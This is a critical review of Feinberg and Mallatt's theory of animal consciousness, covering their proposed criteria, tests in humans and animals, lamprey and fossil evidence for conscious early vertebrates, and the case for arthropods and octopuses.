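Mallatt concedes that the original definition of complex operant learning was "rather vague". He now prefers a criterion from Ginsburg and Jablonka called unlimited associative learning, which is much stricter than the simple association that he and Feinberg had rejected as a sign of experience in 2013. To meet it, an animal has to:

- learn about new stimuli made up of several parts, such as a particular combination of colour and shape
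- build new learning on what it has already learned, again and again
- link two events that have a gap in time between them, which psychologists call trace conditioning
- learn to approach something it used to avoid, and the reverse

This is an improvement, because an experimenter can test each ability separately, but it does not settle which animals pass. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Joseph LeDoux’s theories on consciousness and emotions* (2019) reports on a book in which the neuroscientist finds "no convincing" evidence of instrumental (operant) behaviour outside mammals and birds. The post contrasts this with Feinberg and Mallatt's 2016 book, which cites numerous studies of such learning in fish, amphibians and reptiles. If LeDoux were right, step 2 would return only mammals and birds, and step 3 would list whatever those two groups share.

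### The features

The table follows the lists that Feinberg and Mallatt published in 2020 and Mallatt published in 2021, which are nearly identical.

| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Many neurons | tentatively more than 100,000 |
| Many types of neuron | far more varied cells than in a simple brain |
| Elaborate sense organs | image-forming eyes, and receptors for touch, taste, hearing and smell |
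| Reciprocal hierarchies | signals running both ways, within and between the pathways for different senses, with higher levels strongly influencing lower ones |
| Separate but connected modules | local specialisation combined with coordination across the brain |
| Synchronised oscillations | groups of neurons active in a shared rhythm |
| Prediction | modelling events a fraction of a second ahead |
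| Topographic maps | ordered maps of the surroundings and the body |
| Valence coding | signals that mark things as good or bad |
| Links to movement | pathways into the regions that choose and guide actions |
| Selective attention and arousal | favouring some stimuli over others, and setting the level of alertness |
| Memory | of objects or events the animal has perceived |

Most of the features describe how a brain works rather than which parts it has, so very different brains can share them. Feinberg and Mallatt also link some of the features. For example, complex processing uses a lot of energy, so an animal cannot attend to everything it senses and needs a way to select.

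Valence coding has the same role in feelings as the maps have in the senses. Valence neurons respond according to whether something is good or bad for the animal, unlike neurons in a visual map, which respond to things at particular places. In vertebrates, valence circuits connect widely separated hubs, including the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the habenula, a small structure near the thalamus. Feinberg wrote in 2025 that these feelings do not need the tight mapping that vision does.

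The word "valence" is ambiguous, however. Feinberg's definition, which he takes from the researchers Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, covers both the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience and an "appetitive or aversive" response to a stimulus. An experimenter can find neurons that steer an animal towards sugar and away from acid, but finding them does not show whether the sugar is pleasant to the animal.

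Feinberg and Mallatt have treated the figure of 100,000 neurons cautiously. It appeared with a question mark in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and in Feinberg's 2025 version it became "approximately > 100,000". Feinberg estimates that an adult amphioxus, which he does not count as sentient, could have upward of 20,000 neurons. The figure therefore falls somewhere in the gap between amphioxus and the animals he does count, as would 50,000. It is a fair rough description of the animals the premises selected, and very small insects are a test case for it, but nothing about how neurons work suggests that experience should begin at that number.

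### Feinberg's four variables

In the same 2025 paper, Feinberg reduces the complexity of a nervous system to four variables:

- the number of neurons
- how specialised their functions are
- the number of levels in the neural hierarchy
- how much the levels interact

He proposes that increases in all four variables make new properties, including sentience, more likely to emerge. These variables are more general than the old list, and anatomists could in principle measure them in any animal without first deciding what counts as an elaborate sense organ. But they leave out maps and valence coding, the two features closest to the original premises. A brain could have a great many specialised neurons in a deep, interactive hierarchy and still lack both features.

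Feinberg keeps maps and valence in a separate, longer list in the same paper. He drops synchronised oscillations and selective attention from that list and adds actions that are increasingly voluntary rather than reflexive. He does not weight the variables, and he gives a number only for the neuron count, so awkward cases are hard to decide. The case of the cerebellum implies that interaction can outweigh the number of neurons, but by how much is unknown.

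### What the comparison can establish

The features are on the list because octopuses, among other animals, have them, so finding them all in an octopus is not new evidence that it is conscious. Any three groups of animals will pass a test built from their shared traits. Feinberg comes close to treating the features as new evidence in 2025, when he argues that vertebrates, arthropods, velvet worms and octopuses are all sentient because they all have the complex features that make sentience possible. All the evidence that octopuses have experience is in the two premises, and the list adds nothing to it unless someone links the features to experience in another way.

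The list is also partly circular. Maps are both a premise of the derivation and a feature on the list. The 2020 version includes hierarchies that "let consciousness model events", and the 2025 version includes positive and negative affects that Feinberg describes as "sentient". An anatomist can look for two-way connections in a crab's brain, but cannot look for sentient affects without already knowing whether the crab is sentient.

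Villarreal accuses Feinberg and Mallatt of "vicious circularity", but the charge concerns their claim to have closed the explanatory gap between brain and experience, not how they drew up the list. Villarreal also argues that a theory naming particular brain components has to give substantive reasons for choosing them. Feinberg and Mallatt do have a reason, which is that the components occur together in the animals that satisfy the premises, but it is only as strong as those premises.

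A separate worry is that the list describes large, active animals. *Debunking a myth* notes that the two premises have little to do with speed or mobility, yet they pick out the most mobile groups of animals. The paper takes this as support for the view that consciousness evolves only in highly mobile animals. Irwin (2020), in *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness*, similarly reports the argument that consciousness promotes survival, especially in an animal that is "actively moving about".

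An active life could produce both the maps and the learning whether or not the animal feels anything, and Mallatt counts "active lifestyles" among the traits that the three groups share. If that is the explanation, the agreement between the two premises is unsurprising and doesn't independently confirm either. Feinberg and Mallatt's account of predation faced a similar alternative explanation.

The comparison is stronger because the three groups evolved their complex brains separately, so common ancestry cannot explain the resemblance. But three origins are very few for a comparison involving a dozen features. Mallatt says that he and Feinberg looked for shared features that "logically relate to consciousness". That was sensible, because the list might otherwise have included unrelated traits such as strong muscles, but it meant that existing ideas about consciousness influenced which traits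 they kept.

Even if both premises are true, they do not justify excluding other animals. According to each premise, a certain ability is enough for experience. Mallatt then draws the "implication" that the ability is *required* for experience, which does not follow. Owning a dog is enough to make someone a pet owner, but people can own other pets instead. Likewise, Feinberg and Mallatt described the features in 2020 as "collectively sufficient" for consciousness, which leaves open whether an animal without them could have experience in some other way. They also accept multiple realizability, the thesis that the same kind of mental state can arise from different physical structures, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

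Laurenzi, Raffone and Ehret (2025), in *Animal consciousness*, summarise a proposal by the biologist Thurston Lacalli that conscious experience may have come before full agency. Lacalli distinguishes conscious sensations and "consciously conditioned reflexes" from deliberate choices, which involve memory and intention. If he is right, some animals could have had experiences long before their descendants could learn anything like lever-pressing, and the learning premise would not identify those animals as conscious.

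### Testing the premises in people

Mallatt replies to such objections that the premises are open to revision. He and Feinberg used to call them assumptions, but he now calls them "tentative hypotheses" that future discoveries could refute or support. He proposes testing them in humans, who can report what they experience. Researchers can keep studying how interfering with mapped pathways changes what people perceive, and can check whether unlimited associative learning in people always comes with consciousness.

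This would be the right kind of test, since it compares the proposed sign with experience itself rather than with another sign. The evidence on learning is mixed so far. Mallatt cites Skora and colleagues (2021), who reported evidence that instrumental conditioning in humans requires conscious awareness. Ehret and Romand (2022), in *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, review many cases of learning without awareness. Experimenters have conditioned reflexes in anaesthetised mammals, which supports the decision to exclude classical conditioning. Sleeping people can learn vocabulary. People also usually acquire skills and habits without knowing they are learning, and skills are much closer to what the premise is about.

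The evidence on skills is weaker than it looks, though. Someone learning to ride a bicycle may not know what adjustments they are making, but they still see the road and feel the wobble, which is enough for primary consciousness. To refute the premise, researchers would need to show that people can acquire a complex new behaviour from rewards they never consciously noticed.

Mallatt also defends the method by arguing that integrated information theory, Tononi's account of consciousness, went through long stretches of reasoning before anyone checked it against evidence, while neurobiological naturalism used evidence at nearly every step. He is right about the anatomy and behaviour, but the evidence in steps 2 and 3 shows which animals have maps, learn well and share certain brain traits, not whether those animals have experiences. Mallatt concludes that neurobiological naturalism is still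 in its formative stages and less advanced than he had thought.

### The dissociation test

Mallatt's main prediction for animals is that the features vary together. Species with the most elaborate sense organs should also have the most complex brains, the most memory and the most brain centres for valence. A clear mismatch, such as a large brain with little memory or valence coding, could falsify the theory. He suggests looking at animals "at the cusp" of consciousness, such as some land snails and the alciopids, a group of marine worms. *ANNiKEY Linear*, an identification key to segmented worms, describes alciopids as translucent, open-water animals with one pair of enlarged eyes. Each eye has a cornea, an iris and a lens.

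Nobody appears to have run this test as Mallatt describes it, but some existing findings are relevant. *The marine gastropod Conomurex luhuanus (Strombidae) has high-resolution spatial vision* reports on a conch, a sea snail rather than one of Mallatt's land snails. In behavioural experiments, the conch responded to objects about 1.06 degrees wide, and the spacing of cells in its retina predicts almost the same limit, 1.04 degrees. The finest estimate for other gastropods is around 3.6 degrees. If Mallatt is right, the conch should have an unusually complex brain for a snail, with more memory and more valence coding than its relatives. An ordinary snail's brain would be the sort of mismatch he has in mind.

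*Comparative neuroanatomy suggests repeated reduction of neuroarchitectural complexity in Annelida* compares the brains of many segmented worms. *Tomopteris*, an open-water predator, has a pair of simple lens eyes, but the central mass of fibres in its brain is undifferentiated. The ragworm *Nereis* has clearly marked mushroom bodies, paired structures that are important for learning in insects. A hunting life and lens eyes therefore do not seem to have given *Tomopteris* the more elaborate brain. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison is anatomical and does not measure either worm's memory, and a simple lens eye may form a poor image.

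It is unclear how much this test would prove, whatever the result. If the features varied together in every species, that would fit the theory, but it would fit equally well with the more mundane explanation that active animals need the whole set anyway. If they did not, Feinberg and Mallatt would have to give up the idea of a single package, though they could still say that some smaller group of features produces experience. The test addresses only whether the features belong together and does not measure experience.

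### Looking for human brain signals in other animals

Mallatt also predicts that researchers will find synchronised oscillations and recurrent signalling in fish, crabs and octopuses, and says that failure to find them would falsify the theory. Ehret and Romand's review comes closest to a test across species. They gathered studies of the electrical signals that follow a stimulus in the human brain, identified which signals accompany experience, and looked for the same signals in animals.

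In people, brain activity in roughly the first 180 milliseconds after a stimulus is associated with unconscious processing. A negative wave at about 200 to 250 milliseconds is associated with awareness of the stimulus, and a broad positive wave from about 300 milliseconds with using it to decide or respond. Gamma oscillations, above 30 cycles per second, follow a similar course, appearing first in the sensory areas and then more widely. Ehret and Romand call the stage marked by the negative wave "awareness" and reserve "consciousness" for the stage marked by the positive wave, so their "awareness" is closer to what Feinberg and Mallatt mean by primary consciousness. Even in humans, the negative wave does not prove primary consciousness, because it sometimes appears when people report seeing nothing.

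| Animal | Stimulus | Activity after the stimulus | Ehret and Romand's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | visual target | neurons peak at 225 ms; others track the coming response at 380–1,000 ms | evidence of both stages |
| Rat | heat on a paw | waves and gamma activity at about 150 and 280 ms | evidence of both stages |
| Dolphin | rare tone | negative wave near 200 ms, positive wave near 550 ms | evidence of both stages |
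| Electric fish | several senses | gamma activity and a large negative wave at about 50 ms | inconclusive |
| Cuttlefish | flash of light | positive peaks at 50, 75 and 100 ms, negative wave near 130 ms | inconclusive |
| Fruit fly | object in view | 20–30 cycles per second, stronger when the fly attends | inconclusive |

The fish signals came too early to interpret. Ehret and Romand found no cuttlefish studies that combined recordings with behavioural tests. The fly's rhythm grew stronger when experimenters paired the object with the smell of banana. This might mean that the fly experienced the object, or only that its brain automatically sorts stimuli into good and bad.

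Timing is a weak guide to consciousness in other animals. A signal at 150 milliseconds would count as unconscious in a person, but Ehret and Romand accept it as a possible sign of awareness in a rat because smaller brains may work faster. That is reasonable, but without a rule for how much faster, it is hard to say what 50 milliseconds means in a fish. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, raise the broader problem that markers from human adults are of limited use for beings with a different evolutionary history.

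The results mildly support Feinberg and Mallatt's theory. The electric fish has gamma oscillations that are coherent between neighbouring brain areas. But the recordings came from the pallium, while Feinberg and Mallatt locate most of a fish's sensory experience in the tectum. A proper test would also need recordings from animals that Feinberg and Mallatt class as non-conscious. If sea slugs had similar synchronised rhythms, finding them in fish would provide little support for the theory.

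Mallatt describes a better kind of experiment, in which the same stimulus sometimes reaches consciousness and sometimes does not. In masking, for example, a second image follows the first so quickly that the viewer often misses the first. Researchers can then compare brain activity in the two cases. This works with humans, monkeys and crows, which can all learn to signal what they saw. Mallatt recommends masking for his proposed recordings in fish, crabs and octopuses, but later in the same paper he doubts that fish and insects could be trained well enough for such experiments.

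## The case that the first vertebrates were conscious

Nobody can record from the brain of a Cambrian fish, so Feinberg and Mallatt reason backwards from living animals. If all the members of a group share a complicated organ and the group's nearest relatives lack it, the group's common ancestor probably had it. The two animals that matter most here are amphioxus and the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors split off very early from those of all jawed vertebrates. The argument that Feinberg and Mallatt made in 2013 has four steps:

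1. All living vertebrates have brains in which mapped pathways from several senses converge.
2. That includes lampreys, so the common ancestor of lampreys and jawed vertebrates probably had such a brain too.
3. Amphioxus and tunicates do not have one.
4. Such brains therefore evolved after the vertebrate line separated from amphioxus and tunicates, and before the lamprey line separated from the jawed vertebrates.

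Lampreys and jawed fish probably inherited their similar brains from a common ancestor, because the resemblance is too detailed to have likely evolved twice. Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022), in *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, compared the networks that carry out movements, from the spinal cord up to the midbrain, and called the basic plan "virtually identical" in lampreys and mammals. Lamanna, Hervas-Sotomayor and colleagues (2023), in *A lamprey neural cell type atlas*, measured gene activity in 159,381 brain cells from sea lampreys and found that most of the main classes of cell in adults matched those of a mouse. But lampreys lack a proper cerebellum and the cells that make myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres.

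Step 3 is less secure, because amphioxus might have lost something its ancestors had. Feinberg and Mallatt mention genetic and cellular evidence that the eyes of amphioxus and tunicates became simpler over time. Even on that reading, the first chordates had only slightly more elaborate eyes, so the loss would have been small.

### Where the dates come from

The comparison gives the order of events, and fossils date them to between 560 and 520 million years ago. The older date comes from the earliest body fossils of any bilaterian rather than from a chordate.

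The younger end, set by the oldest vertebrate fossils, is also less certain than it looks. In a note to their timeline, Feinberg and Mallatt say that the three-part brain and the sensory maps are not directly visible in the 520-million-year-old fossils, so they infer both from features that usually accompany them. They write that these traits could conceivably be as recent as the split between lampreys and jawed vertebrates, which they put at 460 million years ago. By their figures, then, comparing living animals shows only that the traits are at least 460 million years old, and the 520-million-year date depends on how one interprets the fossils.

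Later work puts the split earlier. Suryanarayana and colleagues date it to about 560 million years ago, and Lamanna and colleagues use an estimate of 515 to 645 million years ago. If these dates are right, the comparison reaches back to the early Cambrian without evidence from fossil eyes. But they could also place the origin of the vertebrate brain before the window begins, since most of the 515-to-645 range is older than 560 million years. Feinberg and Mallatt distrust such early dates for the same reasons they reject molecular clocks.

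### Amphioxus and the lamprey compared

| | Amphioxus | Adult lamprey |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | one tiny frontal eye that detects light and shadow | paired camera eyes, each with a lens and a three-layered retina |
| Where the eye's signals go | a region matching the rear forebrain and midbrain | thalamus and tectum, in the same order as on the retina |
| Tectum | none, though part of the brain matches the midbrain | layered, with aligned maps from different senses |
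| Front of the forebrain | simple structures at most | olfactory bulb and a small pallium |
| Neural crest and placodes | possible precursors only | full set |
| Hindbrain | unsegmented | segmented, with a touch map of the head |

The frontal eye of a larval amphioxus is about 10 micrometres across and has at most a few dozen cells. *Molecular Fingerprint of Amphioxus Frontal Eye* describes it as the counterpart of the vertebrate eye because of its position, fine structure, gene activity and wiring, but says it is too simple to form an image. *Amphioxus, motion detection, and the evolutionary origin of the vertebrate retinotectal map* (Lacalli, 2018) describes its receptors as a one-dimensional array. A single row can register where light falls along one line, but forming an image takes a sheet of receptors. Lacalli thinks small changes in how the cells divide could have turned the row into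 something more like a retina.

He finds it harder to explain why the retina came to project to the roof of the midbrain in an orderly map. He hypothesizes that the roof of the nerve cord was already linked to a different set of light-sensitive cells, related to the Joseph cells that amphioxus still has. If so, the eyes of early vertebrates used that existing arrangement.

Lacalli has also traced the circuit that makes a young amphioxus flee. As Feinberg describes it, a touch on the snout triggers the escape most easily. Fibres from the snout run to the primary synaptic zone, where input from the frontal eye helps regulate the response. Another area, the post-infundibular neuropile, collects signals from the eye and several other kinds of sensory cell. Amphioxus therefore combines its senses to decide when to swim away, but on Feinberg and Mallatt's account it lacks the maps that would give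 it an image of the threat and the circuits that would make the threat feel bad.

Gattoni, Stemmer and colleagues found that genes known to specify the telencephalon in vertebrates are also active together in amphioxus. This fits Feinberg's later view that the vertebrate and amphioxus forebrains differ in degree.

The top layer of the lamprey's tectum holds a map of the visual field. A deeper layer holds an aligned map from the electric sense, which detects weak electric fields in the water. Suryanarayana and colleagues report that signals from the two senses strengthen each other if they come from the same place and inhibit each other if they conflict. The nearby isthmus nucleus signals to the tectum, and Feinberg and Mallatt suggest that it directs attention to important objects or at least alerts the animal to movement. They also require a reticular formation for arousal, and the lamprey's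 is well developed.

In their 2013 inventory, Feinberg and Mallatt counted the lamprey's "medial pallium" as a hippocampus, the structure that forms memories in other vertebrates. Lamanna and colleagues assign that region to the diencephalon, the rear part of the forebrain, which weakens the anatomical evidence for this item. A lamprey may well store memories somewhere else.

Feinberg and Mallatt also point to the lamprey's behaviour. Parasitic lampreys track fish by sight, smell and probably electric sense, and migrate long distances to spawn. Some males lurk near a mating pair, wrap themselves around the two at the right moment and release their own sperm over the eggs. Feinberg and Mallatt think such a varied life needs conscious senses. This is the least persuasive part of their case, because they say that complex functions in computers don't require consciousness.

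### Neural crest, placodes and *Hoxa2*

Early in a vertebrate embryo's development, a strip of thickened tissue runs along the back and folds up to form the brain and spinal cord. Cells from the inner walls of the folds become the neural crest. They migrate through the body and turn into pigment cells, nearly all the sensory neurons of the trunk and some of those in the head. Thickened patches called placodes form alongside and produce the lens of the eye, the inner ear, the smell receptors and most of the head's sensory neurons.

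Feinberg and Mallatt treat neural crest and placodes as perhaps the most important innovation in the origin of vertebrates, because these tissues gave a larger brain much richer input. Tunicates have pigment-forming cells that look like a rudimentary neural crest, but the cells do not migrate as true crest cells do. Many genes linked to placodes are also active in developing tunicates, which suggests that placodes began to evolve a little before the crest.

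The retina, by contrast, grows out of the brain itself. This fits a proposal by the neuroanatomist Ann Butler that paired eyes came first and the other senses later evolved pathways based on the layout of the visual one. She called the hypothetical animal with eyes but few crest or placode derivatives a "cephalate". In chick embryos, the whole region that will produce placodes starts out specified as lens, as expected if the lens were the original placode. New genes for the retina and lens also seem to have appeared before those for smell and hearing. From this Feinberg and Mallatt infer that the first vertebrate experience was visual, although other researchers have argued on ecological grounds that smell evolved first.

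The genetic evidence that Feinberg and Mallatt stress most concerns *Hoxa2*, a gene that switches other genes on and off. In jawed vertebrates, it helps divide the embryonic hindbrain into segments and arrange the incoming nerve fibres from the face into a map. The biologists Murakami and Kuratani found the same association in lampreys. Amphioxus has a related gene that is active in a strip of its hindbrain, but its hindbrain has no segments and no such map.

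Feinberg and Mallatt's conclusion that "consciousness is in our genes" goes well beyond the finding, which doesn't identify a gene for experience. *Hoxa2* organises the first station of the touch pathway, which in their own theory does not produce experience. Other genes arrange the maps for vision and hearing, and Feinberg and Mallatt found no set of genes common to all three senses. The finding is good evidence that lampreys and mammals inherited their facial touch map from a common ancestor that lived after the split from amphioxus, which supports steps 2 and 3 of the dating argument.

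### Do all living vertebrates pass?

Suzuki (2021), in *Consciousness in Jawless Fishes*, checked lampreys and their relatives the hagfish against the criteria in Feinberg and Mallatt's 2016 book. Adult lampreys met every anatomical requirement, both for experience of the outside world and for feelings. Lamprey larvae did not meet them all.

A lamprey spends several years as a larva, buried in a riverbed and filtering food from the water. Its eyes are immature and detect at most the rough direction of light. The first optic nerve fibres run to the pretectum, just in front of the tectum, similar to the arrangement in amphioxus. The tectum has no layers yet. During metamorphosis the eye matures, the tectum becomes layered and the animal begins to see images. Suzuki suggests that a lamprey may start life non-conscious and become conscious as an adult.

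Lampreys are an unusually useful case because the same animal can be studied before and after metamorphosis, when experience may begin. Lamanna and colleagues identified 92 types of neuron in larvae and 95 in adults, though gene activity differed more sharply between types in adults. A wide variety of neurons is one of Feinberg and Mallatt's special features, but the number of types barely changes. If Suzuki is right, the difference between larva and adult must lie mostly in how the neurons connect. However, metamorphosis probably does not repeat the course of evolution, since fossils indicate that early lampreys had no such larval stage.

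There is much less evidence that the first vertebrates had feelings than that they had sensory maps, because feelings are hard to establish even in adult lampreys. Feinberg and Mallatt's sign of affective consciousness is complex operant learning, and Suzuki found no evidence of it in lampreys. Researchers can obtain only adults that have just metamorphosed or are on their way to spawn, and neither group has an appetite, so food doesn't work as a reward. Experimenters who paired mild lights, sounds, smells or touches with stronger stimuli produced only a limited effect called alpha conditioning, not true Pavlovian conditioning. The lamprey has the dopamine neurons and the habenula that handle reward and punishment in other vertebrates, but its capacity for complex operant learning remains untested.

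The evidence on pain has the same gap. Feinberg and Mallatt cite bony fish that rub an injected spot, stop feeding and avoid the place where they were hurt, sometimes for hours. In one experiment, researchers applied acetic acid to the lips of five carp, and two rubbed their lips on the tank wall. But in 2013 Feinberg and Mallatt described lamprey nociception as primitive and accepted that sharks might not feel much pain. They also noted that lampreys have no myelinated pain fibres, but this is weak evidence against lamprey pain because lampreys have no myelin anywhere.

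Hagfish live mostly in the dark, burrowing in the seabed, and their eyes have degenerated. Suzuki thinks their tectum probably has little or no visual map, though it receives touch and other signals. He marked their sensory maps and the merging of their senses as "Yes ?" and left attention, reward circuits and learning undetermined. Fossils show that the poor eyes are a later specialisation, so hagfish are not evidence against an ancestor that could see. Feinberg and Mallatt imagine that hagfish experience rich, three-dimensional images of smell, touch and taste "in virtual blindness", but at present this is a guess based on the hagfish's relatives.

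### What the fossils add

Fossils can set a minimum age for a group, as Northcutt (2013) explains in *Evolution of Centralized Nervous Systems*, and can reveal unexpected anatomy, but they can't show whether signals from the eye reached a map in the brain.

The best fossil for Feinberg and Mallatt's argument is *Haikouichthys*, a jawless fish from the early Cambrian of China. Researchers widely agree that it was a vertebrate. It has parts of a backbone, prominent eyes, and capsules for the organs of smell and balance, but no trace of its brain survives. The eyes of *Haikouichthys* and of other fish-like animals from the same beds were 0.2 to 0.6 millimetres across, 20 to 60 times as wide as the frontal eye of amphioxus. Feinberg and Mallatt infer from this size that the eyes had a retina with several layers of neurons and formed a two-dimensional image, at least in the larger-eyed *Haikouichthys*.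 They then conclude that the animal had primary consciousness.

It is reasonable to infer from a large eye that the retina formed an image. The next inference, that the tectum mapped this image, relies on lampreys, which have a mapped tectum like every other living fish with good eyes. So the fossils of *Haikouichthys* show that vertebrates with large eyes existed 520 million years ago, but all claims about its brain come from comparing living animals.

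*Haikouella*, a 25-to-30-millimetre animal from the same period, would be more informative if Mallatt and the palaeontologist Jun-Yuan Chen interpreted it correctly. They described paired eyes with dot-like lenses, a hindbrain and the rear part of a forebrain, with at most a weak telencephalon and no ears. Those features would make it very like Butler's cephalate, and Feinberg and Mallatt call it a candidate for the earliest conscious organism on Earth. But the palaeontologist Degan Shu and his co-workers questioned whether it had eyes, a notochord or a brain at all, and Mallatt is not a neutral judge of this dispute. Feinberg and Mallatt's date for the first consciousness does not depend on *Haikouella*, since *Haikouichthys* is just as old, but without it they would lose their main fossil evidence for the order in which the parts appeared.

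### The shift from tectum to pallium

To explain how experience could begin in the tectum yet depend on the cortex in humans, Feinberg and Mallatt propose that its main centre moved to the pallium between about 350 and 180 million years ago. The first amniotes, the group of reptiles, birds and mammals, appeared about 350 to 330 million years ago. Their two main lines separated about 315 million years ago, and the pallium then became more important in each, mostly independently. The shift was complete in mammals by about 200 million years ago and in birds by about 180 million.

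Feinberg and Mallatt attribute the expansion of the pallium in mammals to an early reliance on smell, which the pallium had always processed. They admit that birds are a problem for this explanation, because their pallium also expanded while their sense of smell declined. Birds also kept a large, capable tectum, and Feinberg and Mallatt suggest that in birds and reptiles the tectum and pallium both contribute to consciousness.

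In 2013 Feinberg and Mallatt believed that new studies had "finally solved" how the bird and mammal regions correspond. Gene activity and connections seemed to show that parts of the bird pallium matched the mammalian cortex. But Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) reports that the circuits evolved separately and are not homologous. This agrees with the idea of two independent shifts, but it weakens the inference that birds and mammals generate experience in similar ways because they inherited matching regions.

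The larger difficulty is that the case starts from a claim that later research contradicts. Feinberg and Mallatt wrote that the pallium of fish and amphibians has no role in mapping senses other than smell, and that this claim was "neither original nor disputed". Suryanarayana and colleagues have since described a visual area in the lamprey's pallium that keeps the layout of the retina, and a neighbouring area that maps the body surface. Both receive their signals through the thalamus, as the mammalian cortex does. *From the spinal cord networks to evolutionary insights on the vertebrate forebrain*, the lamprey team's own account, says the smell-only view "turned out to be wrong" and had relied mainly on unsatisfactory techniques.

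Goldfish also have sensory maps in the pallium. In *Sensory maps in the telencephalic pallium of goldfish*, Ocaña, Gómez and colleagues (2026) applied a dye whose fluorescence changes when neurons become active, and filmed the pallium's surface. In six fish, they touched points along the body, and the site of peak activity moved steadily sideways as the touch moved from head to tail (r = 0.87). Tones from 100 to 2,000 hertz produced a similar progression (r = 0.83). Salt, sugar, acid and quinine activated different but overlapping patches. A flash of red light activated a fourth area, but the researchers didn't test whether that area contains a map.

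Ocaña and colleagues cite Feinberg and Mallatt among those who held that such maps were absent or weak in fish. In 2013, Feinberg and Mallatt used goldfish as an extreme example, writing that neither sight nor sound seemed to reach their dorsal pallium at all. That statement might still be correct, because anatomists disagree about which part of a goldfish's pallium corresponds to the dorsal pallium of other animals. But the broader claim that only smell has an orderly representation in the fish pallium no longer holds.

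Feinberg and Mallatt could still treat the tectum as the main centre of experience. According to lesion studies that Ocaña and colleagues cite, goldfish can tell stimuli apart without the mapped pallial regions. The goldfish's pallial maps may also have evolved separately, since most of their signals come through a relay that differs from the thalamus, though Ocaña and colleagues leave open whether they did. But the lamprey evidence makes it likely that the first vertebrates had maps in both the tectum and the pallium. If so, experience did not have to move from one to the other. The pallium may have contributed from the beginning and become more important as it grew.

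### Does experience need a cortex?

Many neuroscientists think that no animal was conscious until the pallium had expanded, because experience needs the cerebral cortex working together with the thalamus, or the equivalent in birds. Lacalli (2021), in *Consciousness as a Product of Evolution*, calls the idea that vertebrate consciousness is entirely a product of this circuitry "widely accepted". Its supporters date the origin of consciousness to roughly the same period in which Feinberg and Mallatt think the pallium took over, 350 to 180 million years ago. They disagree with Feinberg and Mallatt about whether animals experienced anything before that.

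The main evidence for this view comes from brain injury. As Feinberg and Mallatt summarise it, damage to the cortex and thalamus disturbs consciousness in humans, and there is little evidence that other regions, such as the brainstem, supply any of its content. Damage to V1, for example, causes loss of sight. Supporters of the view start with humans, who can report what they experience, and attribute consciousness to other animals only as far as their brains resemble ours.

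Feinberg and Mallatt reply, as they did about blindsight, that evidence from brains organised around a cortex is a poor guide to fish. The pallium might be the wrong place to look for a fish's experience. Lacalli raises the related possibility that the cortex allowed brains to make fuller use of a capacity they already had.

This reply supports fish consciousness only if the tectum does more than a reflex centre would. Feinberg and Mallatt quote amphibian researchers who wrote that the tectum handles visual "perception" and the "recognition" of objects, and they italicize both words as suggesting visual consciousness. But neuroscientists routinely use these words for processing that may or may not be conscious, so the quotation is weak evidence that the tectum produces conscious vision.

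*The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* reports that damage to the tectum badly impairs a fish's ability to orient itself, in some cases more than removing its eyes. The tectum must therefore do more than pass on visual signals. Suryanarayana and colleagues describe how the tectum turns an animal towards one object and away from another. They also report that an animal with an inactive tectum no longer reacts to looming objects.

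But they describe much the same functions in the mammalian superior colliculus, which Feinberg and Mallatt do not count as a seat of experience. They also write that the midbrain and lower centres can trigger and carry out movements, but that the forebrain adapts those movements to the animal's needs and goals. If that is right, the tectum looks more like a system for guiding movement well than the place where a fish decides what matters. A fish's tectum is more elaborate than the mammalian superior colliculus, but this answers the objection only if Feinberg and Mallatt can say how much elaboration consciousness requires.

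The pallial maps may help Feinberg and Mallatt's case more than the tectum does. In 2013, a critic could say that the lamprey lacked any counterpart of the mapped sensory cortex. Maps have since been found in its pallium, so theories that place experience there now give less reason to exclude the first vertebrates. A critic can still require the two-way connections between cortex and thalamus found in mammals. The lamprey's thalamus sends signals to its pallium, and some pallial neurons send signals back, but Suryanarayana and colleagues say it is not known whether any of these return connections are dedicated to the thalamus, as some are in mammals.

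Feinberg and Mallatt recommended recording from reptiles as well as from fish and amphibians. Reptiles have both a large tectum and a simple cortex, and every theory in this dispute treats them as the transitional group. But by 2013 researchers had hardly studied their sensory processing with consciousness in mind.

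## The case for insects, other arthropods and octopuses

Insects have no tectum, pallium or thalamus, so the argument about the first vertebrates does not apply to them directly. Feinberg and Mallatt looked for other structures that do the same jobs, and for the same kind of learning.

Feinberg and Mallatt were at first cautious about arthropods, partly because insect brains might be too small. By 2018 they had put this doubt aside because they thought the evidence for maps and learning in arthropods outweighed it.

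Bumblebees provide some of the best evidence on learning. In 2017 Olli Loukola, Lars Chittka and colleagues trained them to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water, which bees do not do in the wild. Bees that had watched a trained bee learned faster, and they often used a ball nearer the centre than the one the trained bee had moved. Like a rat pressing a lever, the bee coordinates its whole body in a new behaviour to get a reward. However, some insects keep feeding while a predator eats them from behind, which is hard to reconcile with their feeling pain as mammals do.

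Many researchers now take insect consciousness seriously. *Phenomenal interface theory*, a 2025 paper on basic consciousness, quotes the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which describes consciousness as a "realistic possibility" in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects.

Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review evidence on emotion, attention, prediction and sleep, but conclude that there can be "no formal certainty". Feinberg and Mallatt make the much stronger claim that every arthropod is conscious.

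### Why there would be several origins

If vertebrates, arthropods and octopuses have experience and most of their relatives do not, then experience either arose several times or arose once and disappeared from many lines. In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) argue for separate origins, partly because the more immediate ancestors of the three groups had different kinds of brains. A single origin would mean that the ancestors of nematodes, clams, earthworms and amphioxus each lost experience. Three gains require fewer steps than one gain and many losses, but counting steps is only a rough guide because animals lose complex organs more easily than they gain them.

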